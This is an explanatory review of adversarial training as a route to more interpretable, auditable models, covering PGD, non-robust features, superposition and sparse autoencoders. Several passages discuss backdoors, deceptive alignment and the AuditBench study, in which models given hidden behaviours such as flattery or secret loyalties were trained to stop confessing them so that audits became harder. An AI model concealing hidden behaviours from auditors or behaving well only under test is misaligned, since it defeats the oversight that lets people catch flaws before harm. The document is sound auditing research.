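# Adversarial training as a way to make AI models easier to interpret and audit

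## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

Adversarial training trains a neural network on inputs that an attacking program has slightly altered to make the network fail. Developers use it mainly as a defence, because it makes the network harder to fool. Some researchers propose also using it because it may make the network easier for people to understand. On this view, developers should make models that matter for safety robust even if nobody expects an attack, so that inspectors can more easily see what the models respond to and where they go wrong.

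Interpretability tools describe a network's computations in terms people can follow. Most of them study the network after training, without changing it. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of over 300 works, calls these tools post hoc. It distinguishes them from intrinsic methods, which change the training so that the finished network is easier to study, and it counts adversarial training as an intrinsic method. The difference matters in judging the proposal because an intrinsic method changes the model people will use and may make it less accurate, while a useless post hoc tool only wastes some of an auditor's time.

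### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, changes too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a photograph of a dog "boat". According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), attackers can find such a change for virtually any image that a standard network classifies correctly. Random noise fools the same network only when it is very strong. The attacker's small change succeeds because of its direction, which the attacker works out from the network itself.

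A norm measures the size of a change to an image as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attack may make, measured in a stated norm. The value of ε means little without the norm, because the same change can have very different sizes in different norms. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1 and all of them shift by 0.03, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of about 11.6.

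### The training problem and how PGD approximates it

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ (the network's adjustable numbers) that give the lowest average loss. The loss L(x, y; θ) measures how wrong the network's output is for an input x with correct label y. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here δ is the perturbation and E is the average over the data. For each input, the inner maximization finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimization finds the parameters that make the average of those worst-case losses as small as possible. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this form to describe attack and defence together,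 with the maximization as the attack and the minimization as the training.

Nobody has a practical way to solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so attacks approximate it. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps that raise the loss and pulls each one back inside the budget. (The name comes from treating this as descent on the negative of the loss.) Under an ℓ∞ budget, one step is

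xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y; θ)) ]

The sign of the gradient ∇ₓL at each value in the image shows whether a small increase in that value would raise or lower the loss. The attack ignores the gradient's size and moves each value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the limit. If a value starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, and its gradient stays positive, three steps take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. With an ℓ2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is no more than ε.

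Once the attack has produced an altered image, training proceeds as usual, updating the parameters to reduce the loss on that image with its correct label. The attack then runs again on the next batch, against the updated network. According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, the extra gradient computations mean that adversarial training sometimes takes as much as fifty times the computation of standard training.

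PGD finds strong perturbations but is not guaranteed to find the strongest. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and the team conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. Robustness is a matter of degree. Their best model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the figure was 46%. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that resistance under one norm may not carry over to another. So a robust model is one that resists perturbations within a stated budget, to some measured extent, and a standard model is one trained in the ordinary way.

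### What an auditor works with

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents and uses, such as the pointed ears a classifier might use to tell cats from dogs. A unit, or neuron, is a single component of the network whose activation varies with the input. If a unit is active for pictures with pointed ears and inactive otherwise, an auditor might guess that it detects pointed ears, and could test this by switching it off and checking whether the classifier gets worse at recognizing cats. Many cases are less clear because some units respond to several unrelated features.

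Feature synthesis means generating inputs that strongly activate a unit or output, to learn what it responds to. The auditor might start from random noise and follow the gradient much as PGD does, but to increase the unit's activation. If ears appear in the resulting image, the unit may respond to ears. Researchers call this feature visualization when the result is an image for a person to look at. The similarity to PGD suggests a problem. In a standard model, the same faint patterns that fool the classifier can also increase a unit's activation, leaving the auditor with a picture no one can interpret.

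A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model, and its trigger is the input pattern that sets it off. For example, a backdoored traffic-sign classifier might work normally except that it labels any sign with a small yellow square "speed limit". Many papers call a backdoor a trojan.

An audit examines a model to find flaws or hidden behaviour before they cause harm. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a test bed for audits of language models. They trained 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model with public weights, giving each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI agent then investigated each model by chatting with it, usually with one extra tool available, and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

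### How the proposal took shape

Before adversarial training was recommended as a way to make models easier to interpret, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared standard and robust image classifiers in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They found that plain feature visualization produced recognizable pictures on the robust networks but mostly meaningless patterns on the standard ones. They argued that robustness had benefits beyond security. People do not notice small perturbations, so a model forced to ignore them should tend to use the features that people use.

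A 2022 survey by Räuker and colleagues discussed this result and suggested combining intrinsic methods with post hoc ones. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, developed the suggestion into a research programme in twelve forum essays, beginning in February 2023 with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*. In the eleventh, he urged researchers to find out how much feature synthesis and other tools could reveal about a network developed using adversarial training and other intrinsic methods. He hoped that better tools would eventually support formal requirements for auditing.

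*Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (Bereska, 2024) set out a research plan, without experiments, that included reverse-engineering robust models and designing training methods that use robustness to improve interpretability. In September 2026, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compared matched standard and robust versions of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model. Its broader motivation was the question of whether robustness can improve model auditing. For most of its history, the proposal has therefore relied on work with image classifiers.

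### Three claims that are easy to run together

Supporters of the proposal may mean that robust models look clearer, that people understand them better, or that audits of them find more flaws. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and each could be true even if the next is false.

The appearance of an explanation is the easiest property to measure. One can inspect visualizations, or count how many pixels stand out in a saliency map, an image that marks the parts of the input to which the output is most sensitive. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the sparser maps of robust models to the training objective. In rough terms, a small perturbation δ raises the loss by about δ · ∇ₓL. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the worst δ shifts every input value by ε in the harmful direction, so the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the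 absolute values of the gradient's entries. Training against that worst case therefore penalizes the sum, which tends to push many of the entries towards zero. The paper's experiments confirm that adversarial training lowers this sum on average. Sparser maps are therefore to be expected, whether or not the remaining pixels give a person accurate information about the model.

Räuker and colleagues argue that an interpretation is a hypothesis, useful only to the extent that it helps people make correct predictions. To test understanding, an experimenter could show people visualizations of a unit, then ask which of two new photographs will activate it more. Their survey cites work in which people sometimes predicted a unit's responses better from natural images than from synthesized ones, so even a vivid synthesized image may be less informative. It is also uncertain whether tidier internals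 make a model easier to understand. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi found that adversarial training of very small artificial models reduced superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that they overlap. Elimadi left open whether the same reduction in real models would make them meaningfully more interpretable.

A natural way to test the claim about audits is to plant a flaw in a model and see whether auditors find it. The survey recommended this, and *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) did it with a benchmark of 12 trojans of three types. The researchers tried 16 attribution and saliency tools and seven earlier feature synthesis methods. The synthesis methods did better but still left much room for improvement. Testing the proposal itself would require planting the same flaw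 in a standard model and a robust one, and giving auditors the same tools and time with each.

Even a good understanding of a model may not be enough for an audit to succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which produced accurate clues on their own often failed to help the agent running the audit. The agent might neglect the tool, fail to separate the useful clues from noise, or fail to turn evidence into a hypothesis. It did best with a tool that didn't look inside the model, in which a helper model wrote many varied text openings for the target to continue. Its success rate was 58.0% with this tool and 35.5% with ordinary chat alone. Making a model's internals clearer would help only the audits that use them.

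### Norm-bounded and behavioural adversarial training

"Adversarial training" also covers two different procedures. The first, norm-bounded adversarial training, is the min-max problem above, in which an attack searches the perturbations within a budget ε. It applies to text as well as images. Elimadi, for instance, attacked the vectors that represent words and word fragments inside GPT-2 Small, using ten PGD steps and an ℓ2 budget of 5 to 10% of the vectors' average length. The second, latent adversarial training (LAT), perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its input.

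Behavioural adversarial training means fine-tuning a model on a collection of prompts that made it misbehave. It has no norm or ε. Sheshadri and colleagues used it to make their models harder to audit, because the models often confessed to their hidden behaviour when asked. An automated pipeline wrote prompts that drew out confessions, a second language model removed the revealing parts of the answers, and the researchers trained the target model on the rewritten answers. For half of the models, they used a stronger variant that also penalized the original confessions.

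Audits became harder as a result. This may not count against the proposal, because the training taught the model to keep quiet about the particular fact an auditor most wants to learn, whereas norm-bounded training penalizes any rise in the loss that a small perturbation can cause. How much harder the audits became also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. In models that had learned it from documents describing it, the text-opening tool still succeeded in 82.6% of audits after the stronger variant, against 86.6% after the milder one. In models that had learned it from example conversations, the tool's smaller advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) cautions that in all such comparisons the AuditBench team did not explicitly hold constant how strongly each variant showed its behaviour, and a behaviour that a model shows less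 often may be harder to find for that reason alone.

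## The argument that robustness and interpretability are one engineering problem

In the ninth of his twelve essays, published in 2023, Stephen Casper argued that interpretability and the study of attacks on neural networks are inseparable. Researchers often treat attacks as a security problem and interpretability as a separate effort to understand the networks. If Casper is right, there is reason to expect that a model trained to resist attacks will also be easier to inspect. His case rests on four links, which he restated in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of a podcast on AI safety research.

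### The four links

Casper first claims that making a network more robust tends to make it more interpretable, and vice versa. His main example is that Engstrom and colleagues obtained recognizable feature visualizations from robust networks. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues also found that saliency maps followed edges and other visible features in robust networks but looked like noise in standard ones. Conversely, several teams have found that training networks to have cleaner saliency maps made them harder to fool.

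He also argues that interpretability tools can and should guide attacks. An engineer who knows what a network responds to should be able to make it fail. For example, if a tool suggests that a classifier recognizes buses mainly by their yellow paint, the engineer can edit a photograph to turn a van yellow and see whether the label changes. A successful attack is good evidence that the tool's explanation is correct.

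Attacks can in turn help people interpret a network, because each one reveals something about it. Filan gave the example of a program that researchers trained to beat the strongest Go-playing models. It generally played so badly that a beginner could beat it after a day or two of lessons. But a decent player could study how it beat the strong models and copy the strategy, which suggests people had learned something about those models' weaknesses.

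The remaining link between robustness and interpretability is that methods from both may help expose flaws whose triggers are hard to find. A model might behave well on every input its developers try but badly on some rare one, even though a substantial part of its internal machinery serves the bad behaviour. Backdoors are one example. Another is deceptive alignment, in which a model with the wrong aims behaves well during training and testing. Ordinary tests will probably miss such a flaw, but the machinery is there even when the trigger is absent. Researchers can look for it directly using mechanistic interpretability, which aims to work out the algorithms inside a network. Latent adversarial training (LAT) might set off the behaviour through the activations, without anyone finding the input that would normally trigger it.

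Räuker and colleagues also list four connections, but they count the two directions of Casper's first claim separately and omit hidden flaws. They mention a method, relaxed adversarial training, in which interpretability helps make a model robust. Evan Hubinger described it in 2019 in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, building on a proposal by Paul Christiano. Christiano imagined an adversary that searches for inputs on which a model would behave unacceptably, so that training can penalize that behavior. But the adversary may be unable to produce some of these inputs. For example, a model might misbehave only when it receives a message signed with a secret key that its developers don't have.

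Christiano therefore let the adversary propose a pseudo-input, which is a description such as "an input that contains X", rather than an actual input. For this to work, it must still be easy enough for the model to avoid behaving unacceptably on every pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input that exposes bad behaviour, if there is any. The first condition rules out descriptions like "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", since any model would by definition fail on them. Interpretability matters for the second condition, because the adversary has to judge what the model would do on an input that nobody can supply.

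Casper points out that all eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI in a later review by Hubinger call for interpretability tools or some form of adversarial training. This shows what people designing such proposals think they need, but it isn't evidence that the methods work.

The claim that robust networks are more interpretable is the only part of this argument directly relevant to whether to make a model robust before auditing it. The other parts, using interpretability tools to design attacks and learning from attacks, apply to standard models too. It is therefore important to understand why robust networks look clearer.

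### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed an explanation. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let a feature be any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

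E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has done the worst the budget allows:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary photographs, but small, deliberate changes to the image can make it misleading. Standard training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, so it doesn't favor ears or a tail over a faint texture that predicts equally well. On this account, an adversarial example works by altering non-robust features that help the network classify ordinary photographs correctly.

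To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For example, they perturbed a photograph of a dog slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the perturbations were just quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

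When the team chose each new label at random, the new network was 63.3% accurate on CIFAR10, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original images and 10% for guessing. On a version of the ImageNet photograph collection with a few broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish, it was 87.9% accurate, compared with 96.6% for training on the original images. The team also tried a harder version in which they relabelled every class as a fixed other class, so that all the dogs became "cats", for instance. A network that relied on the visible features would then call real dogs cats, but the new network was still 43.7% accurate on CIFAR10 and 64.4% accurate on the ImageNet classes.

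The lower scores, from the fixed swaps, are the better evidence. Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that a perturbation towards "cat" may include faint traces of visible cat features. A simple classifier limited to ten robust features and trained on the randomly labelled images reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR10 photographs, so visible features could explain a fair part of the 63.3%. When Goh repeated the test with the fixed swaps, accuracy was 6.8%, which is below chance, so visible features don't seem to explain the lower scores.

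Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until a robust network represented the two in nearly the same way. The new images mostly contained features that the robust network used. Standard training on these images, without adversarial examples, produced a network with considerable robustness. This suggests that a network's vulnerability depends on the features in its training data as well as on the training method.

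An explanation of a standard network in terms of ears and tails therefore leaves out some of what the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They add that constraining a visualization to look natural hides features the model depends on. If they are right, a clearer explanation requires a different model, and adversarial training is one way to get it.

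### A worked example

Tsipras and colleagues built a small problem in which robustness and accuracy provably conflict. In a version with round numbers, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong input equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. Another 100 weak inputs are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.2y and standard deviation 1, so the sign of each one matches the label only about 58% of the time.

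Averaging the weak inputs cancels out most of their noise. The average still has mean 0.2y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√100 = 0.1, so it has the wrong sign only if the noise moves it more than two standard deviations toward the opposite sign. Predicting y from the sign of the average is therefore right 97.7% of the time, which is more accurate than using the strong input alone.

Now suppose an attacker can change every input by up to 0.4. Shifting each weak input by 0.4 against the label moves the mean of the average from 0.2y to −0.2y, so the same rule is right only 2.3% of the time. The attacker can move the strong input no closer to zero than 0.6 or −0.6, so its sign doesn't change. A rule that uses only the strong input is right 90% of the time, with or without the attack.

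The conflict applies to every classifier, because a theorem in the paper implies that, with these numbers, 97.7% clean accuracy limits accuracy under the attack to about 20%. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, if the weak inputs are somewhat more informative, adversarial training of a linear classifier finds the robust rule on its own, while standard training finds a rule that is over 99% accurate on clean inputs and under 1% accurate under attack.

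The robust rule is 7.7 percentage points less accurate on clean data, but understanding it requires reading only one weight instead of 100 that mean little individually. The example guarantees this by making the only robust feature a single number, whereas the robust features of a photograph could be numerous and hard to separate. The same paper provides some support from real data, using a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens. After standard training, the classifier gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, but after adversarial training it ignored them.

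Accuracy and robustness do not always conflict. Ilyas and colleagues describe a case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training produces an equally accurate one that is easy to fool. In that case, robust training would not reduce accuracy.

### Could regularization explain both properties?

Regularization might also explain the link. It means constraining a model during training, for example by penalizing large weights, so that it fits the data less closely. If adversarial training is a strong regularizer, it might make a network respond more smoothly to its inputs. That could make the network harder to fool and its saliency maps cleaner, without any deeper connection between the two. Some other regularizer might then give an auditor equally clean maps with less computation.

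Casper reviewed seven pieces of evidence on whether adversarial examples come from useful features or from bugs, meaning flaws in a particular network that have nothing to do with useful patterns in the data. He judged three of them inconclusive. Two were the link between robustness and interpretability and the loss of clean accuracy that often follows adversarial training, because regularization could explain both. The third was that an attack designed for one network often fools others. The networks might have learned the same useful features, but they might also have learned the same mistake.

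One reader asked in the comments what Casper meant by "regularizers", a word that covers methods that do quite different things. Some evidence suggests that adversarial training behaves like a regularizer. Tsipras and colleagues found that it raised clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered clean accuracy when they were plentiful. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* lists insufficient regularization among five competing theories of why networks are vulnerable, and notes that several could be true together.

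Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate the two effects. They trained networks to have small gradients that also resembled a target saliency map for each image, taken from a robust network. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same maps with the pixels randomly shuffled. People can't interpret a shuffled map, but training towards it still shrinks the gradients.

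On CIFAR10, under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 4/255, a standard network was 0.7% accurate. The network trained on shuffled maps reached 29.2%, and the one trained on intact maps reached 46.6%. Both had a clean accuracy of about 86%. So smaller gradients alone gave a large part of the benefit, and meaningful maps added to it. With double the attack budget, the shuffled maps helped very little (1.9% accuracy, against 14.3% for the intact ones). On MNIST, shuffling a growing share of the pixels reduced robustness even though the gradients kept shrinking, which is hard to explain if small gradients are all that matters.

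This is decent evidence that regularization isn't the whole explanation, but it has two weaknesses. The intact maps came from an adversarially trained network, so they may have passed on its robust features whether or not people could read the maps. The experiment also shows only that making gradients resemble clear saliency maps adds robustness, while an auditor needs to know how much adversarial training helps a person understand a network.

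### Adversarial examples that are just bugs

The case for non-robust features then depends heavily on the experiment with the strange labels, the only one of the seven pieces of evidence that Casper called strong. If adversarial examples were merely bugs, a standard network might classify ordinary photographs using features that people can recognize, and its vulnerability would be a separate defect. Fixing that defect wouldn't necessarily make the network easier to explain.

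In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that at least some adversarial examples are of this kind. Nakkiran changed the attack so that it had to fool one network while ten similar networks, trained from different random starting points, still gave the right answer. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the new attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but the same images fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Images made with ordinary PGD fooled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then used the new perturbations to repeat the experiment with fixed label swaps. The resulting network was 2.5% accurate on ordinary photographs, because it had learned the visible features together with their wrong labels.

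Even with ordinary PGD, the repeat gave a weaker result than the original. The network gave the correct label for 23.7% of ordinary photographs and the swapped label for 40.4%, so it had relied more on what people can see than on the hidden patterns. With an ℓ2 budget, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%, so the network had relied more on the hidden patterns. How much a network relies on these patterns seems to depend on the attack that produced its training images.

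A second demonstration used images that were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight noise, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule can classify such images correctly even under very large perturbations. Nakkiran trained a network on them, and it was robust after one pass through the data. By the time it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a tiny perturbation could change its answer on almost every test image. The images contained no subtle pattern for an attacker to exploit, so the vulnerability here came from fitting the wrong labels.

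In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied for the original team that they had never meant to rule out bugs. They claimed that useful non-robust features exist, so removing every bug would still leave networks vulnerable. They thought the new attack supported this claim, because perturbations that failed to fool other networks also failed to teach a new network anything useful. Casper replied that these bugs appear only when someone adds a special term to the attack, so ordinary attacks probably find features more often. That is a reasonable answer to the first demonstration, but it doesn't address the black and white images, where standard training on noisy labels was enough.

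One reader of Casper's essay argued that only targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, can help settle the question. Both experiments with mislabelled images used targeted attacks. Another reader was surprised that Casper counted the evidence on superposition in favour of features, since overlapping features could make networks vulnerable by accident. Casper answered that deep, narrow networks tend to be more robust than shallow, wide ones, even though they have to pack more information into each neuron.

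The disagreement has continued. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful. It proposes that if they are as useful as the features of natural images, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that the theory of non-robust features leaves out adversarial examples that come from blind spots in one set of weights, and it treats these separately from examples that rely on non-robust features. Casper writes in the summary of his essay that adversaries are "definitively" features, but the evidence better fits his more cautious statement in the body, that the truth is somewhere in between and mostly on the side of features.

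### What follows for someone planning an audit

If the argument holds, even better tools won't let auditors fully explain a standard image classifier in familiar terms, because some of what the classifier uses has no counterpart in human perception. Casper thinks that people may never fully understand such a network intuitively, however hard they try. He thinks a complete explanation probably can't consist of features that people grasp intuitively, but he doesn't conclude that one is impossible. He is confident in this claim only for vision.

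Filan objected that a pattern can look random and still have an explanation that people understand, just as a proof can make sense of a puzzling regularity in mathematics. Casper accepted this. He had been thinking of a person who looks at part of a network and describes it in words, and he agreed that researchers might describe networks in other terms, such as the particular perturbations the networks respond to. He expected this to need a great deal of automation. The limit therefore applies most clearly to audits that rely on people looking at pictures.

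Even if robustness and interpretability are one engineering problem, robust training may not be the best use of a developer's effort. An auditor may not need a complete explanation to find a serious flaw, and other changes to training could also help. Räuker and colleagues cite a study in which compressing a network left neurons that were easier to interpret, with only a marginal change in performance. They also warn that developers may not adopt interpretable methods that make their models less competitive. Casper expected most methods of this kind to reduce performance somewhat, and wanted researchers to look for combinations that give the most interpretability for a given loss of performance. He suggested that adversarial training might do this better than pruning, which removes weights from a network, but he had no comparison to support the suggestion.

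## Superposition as a possible common cause

The theory of non-robust features describes which patterns a network learns from its data, but it doesn't explain how the network stores them or why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Some researchers think one way of storing features, called superposition, makes networks easy to fool and hard to interpret. If so, adversarial training should reduce superposition, and interpretability tools should work better on the resulting network. Experiments since 2022 have tested parts of this idea, with conflicting results.

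### Storing more features than there are dimensions

The activations of a layer with 512 neurons are a list of 512 numbers, or a point in a 512-dimensional space. Researchers often assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in this space. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the activations move in its direction. At most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another, so the layer can keep at most 512 features completely separate. Far more directions fit if they only have to be nearly at right angles, and how many fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

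A network in superposition uses this extra room to represent more features than it has dimensions. Because the features' directions overlap, one active feature makes others look slightly active too, an effect called interference. The network can tolerate interference if its features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs, since only a few are then active at once.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this with a very small network. Its input x is a list of made-up feature values, most of them zero. A matrix W compresses the list into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and the network then uses the same matrix to reconstruct the original list:

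x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b holds a constant, called a bias, for each feature. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared difference between x and x′.

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. The matrix WᵀW has a row and a column for every feature, and each off-diagonal entry measures how much two features overlap. These entries would all be zero if there were no interference. The network can learn negative biases that cancel small amounts of interference. If the sum of the interference and the bias is below zero for an absent feature, ReLU sets it to exactly zero.

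The amount of superposition depends on how sparse the features are. Suppose a network has two dimensions in which to store five features. If the features are always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four of them in two antipodal pairs, meaning that the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. Each pair shares one dimension, where positive values represent one feature and negative values the other, so the reconstruction fails only when both are active. At 90% sparsity, the network stores all five features, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

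### How an attacker could exploit interference

Suppose a feature has a bias of −0.3 and overlaps with 50 other features by 0.1 each. On an ordinary input, the feature is absent and two of the others are fully active, with a value of 1. They contribute 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, and the bias brings the total to −0.1, so ReLU returns zero and the network correctly treats the feature as absent.

Now suppose an attacker raises all 50 of the others by 0.1. Each contributes 0.01, but together they add 0.5. After the bias, 0.2 remains, so the network acts as if the feature were present.

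The attacker's change has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.71, half the 1.41 needed to switch on two features fully, and no value moves by more than 0.1. But the changes add up to 5, compared with 2 for the ordinary input. Spreading a change over many features therefore helps an attacker under an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit, but does not help under a limit on the sum of the changes.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that the damage can build up in a deep network because falsely active features in one layer become part of the input to the next. They also suggest that adversarial perturbations look like noise because the features an attacker changes may have nothing in common except that they overlap with the target.

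Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became easier to attack as they stored more features per dimension. They measured features per dimension by dividing the sum of the squared weights in W by the number of dimensions. The sum roughly counts the stored features, because a stored feature's direction has a length of about 1 and an ignored feature's about 0. They also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition but removed it completely only when the attacks were 80% as large as the inputs.

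They noted that superposition would also explain why robust models perform worse on ordinary inputs, since these models would store fewer features. It could also explain why robust models might be easier to interpret. But the team hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

Casper objected that the experiment showed only a correlation, since a network that has to learn more features may be easier to fool simply because the attacker has more features to use. He also distrusted the measure of features per dimension, because in many networks doubling a layer's weights would quadruple the measure without changing any classification. A reader replied that this doesn't apply to the toy network, which uses the same matrix to compress and to reconstruct, so rescaling the weights changes its output. Casper said he had not had this in mind. Another measure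 in the paper, which doesn't depend on scale, broadly agrees with the one he criticized.

Casper's main objection was that deep, narrow networks tend to be more robust than shallow, wide ones, even though he expected more superposition in the narrow networks' layers. One reader saw no reason to expect more superposition in the narrow networks if both kinds had the same total number of neurons and learned the same features. Casper replied that the answer depends on whether superposition is defined for single layers or whole networks. It is hard to say who is right without measuring superposition in those networks.

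### Changing robustness and looking for less superposition

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, varying how often each feature was active. As in the earlier work, networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, apart from a dip in vulnerability where the features formed antipodal pairs. They then went further by changing robustness directly, training new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, with an ℓ2 attack budget of 10% of the input's norm. At a given sparsity, these robust networks stored fewer features per dimension than the original ones.

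Gorton and Lewis examined one pair of networks closely and found that the average overlap between features was about twice as high in the standard network as in the robust one. An attack on the standard network activated many overlapping features at once, while the robust network's activity was sparse and similar on clean and attacked inputs. Robust networks were also often harder to fool than their amount of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that robustness depends on which features overlap, as well as how many features there are.

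Both networks in a pair learned from the same kind of data, so differences in the data can't explain the result. But the result doesn't fully answer Casper's first objection, because the robust networks also stored fewer features, so the attacker had fewer to exploit.

In a real network, nobody has a list of the true features, so researchers can't calculate the overlaps directly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a small, separate network that learns to describe a layer's activations with a few active entries from a large dictionary of features. Given a list of activations a, it calculates a longer list z and uses it to rebuild the original:

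z = ReLU(Ua + c)

a′ = Vz

Here U, V and c are numbers that the SAE learns. Each column of V is a direction in the layer's space, and each entry of z determines how much of that direction to add. Without a further constraint, the SAE could use thousands of entries at once. A common solution is to train it to minimize

‖a − a′‖² + λ · Σ|zᵢ|

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes nonzero entries of z, so most entries end up at zero, and a larger λ makes z sparser. A TopK SAE instead keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Ideally, each nonzero entry stands for one feature, even if the layer stores many features in superposition.

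Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on four versions of the image classifier ResNet-18, all trained on ImageNet. One was a standard model and the other three were robust, with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active entries (8, 16 or 32), SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust models more accurately. They took this as a sign of less superposition, because an SAE trained on a layer with more superposition has more features to learn and has to represent more active features with the same number of entries.

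Another possible explanation, which the team didn't think of, is that robust training makes the activations vary in fewer directions. A fixed number of entries would then capture more of the variation, even if the features overlapped as much as before. The paper also gives layer widths of 256 to 2,048, but the last layers of a standard ResNet-18 have a width of 512, so anyone repeating the experiment should check which network the team used.

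The SAEs provided a second piece of evidence. In the last group of layers, images attacked with PGD activated about 351 SAE features on average, while clean images activated 126. This fits the idea that attacks work by changing many features slightly at once. But images attacked with a weaker method, which takes a single gradient step, activated only about 128, so the effect depends heavily on the attack.

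In toy networks, Gorton and Lewis could change superposition and observe the effect on robustness, or change robustness and observe the effect on superposition. They acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in a real network, so there they could test only whether robust training affected it. They conclude that superposition is probably one cause of adversarial examples, and they take seriously the possibility that it is the main one, but their experiments can't measure how much it contributes.

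### Which features does adversarial training remove?

In August 2026, Elimadi used the same toy network to investigate why adversarial training reduces superposition. Elimadi proposed that the training makes the network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer to store. To test this, Elimadi labelled 30 of the 100 features robust and multiplied their values by 6.0, then labelled the other 70 non-robust and multiplied theirs by 0.2.

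At each of four sparsity levels between 78% and 90%, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 features labelled non-robust. A feature counted as dropped if the length of its column in W was below 0.01. At the two highest sparsity levels, the standard network kept all 100 features, so adversarial training caused the difference.

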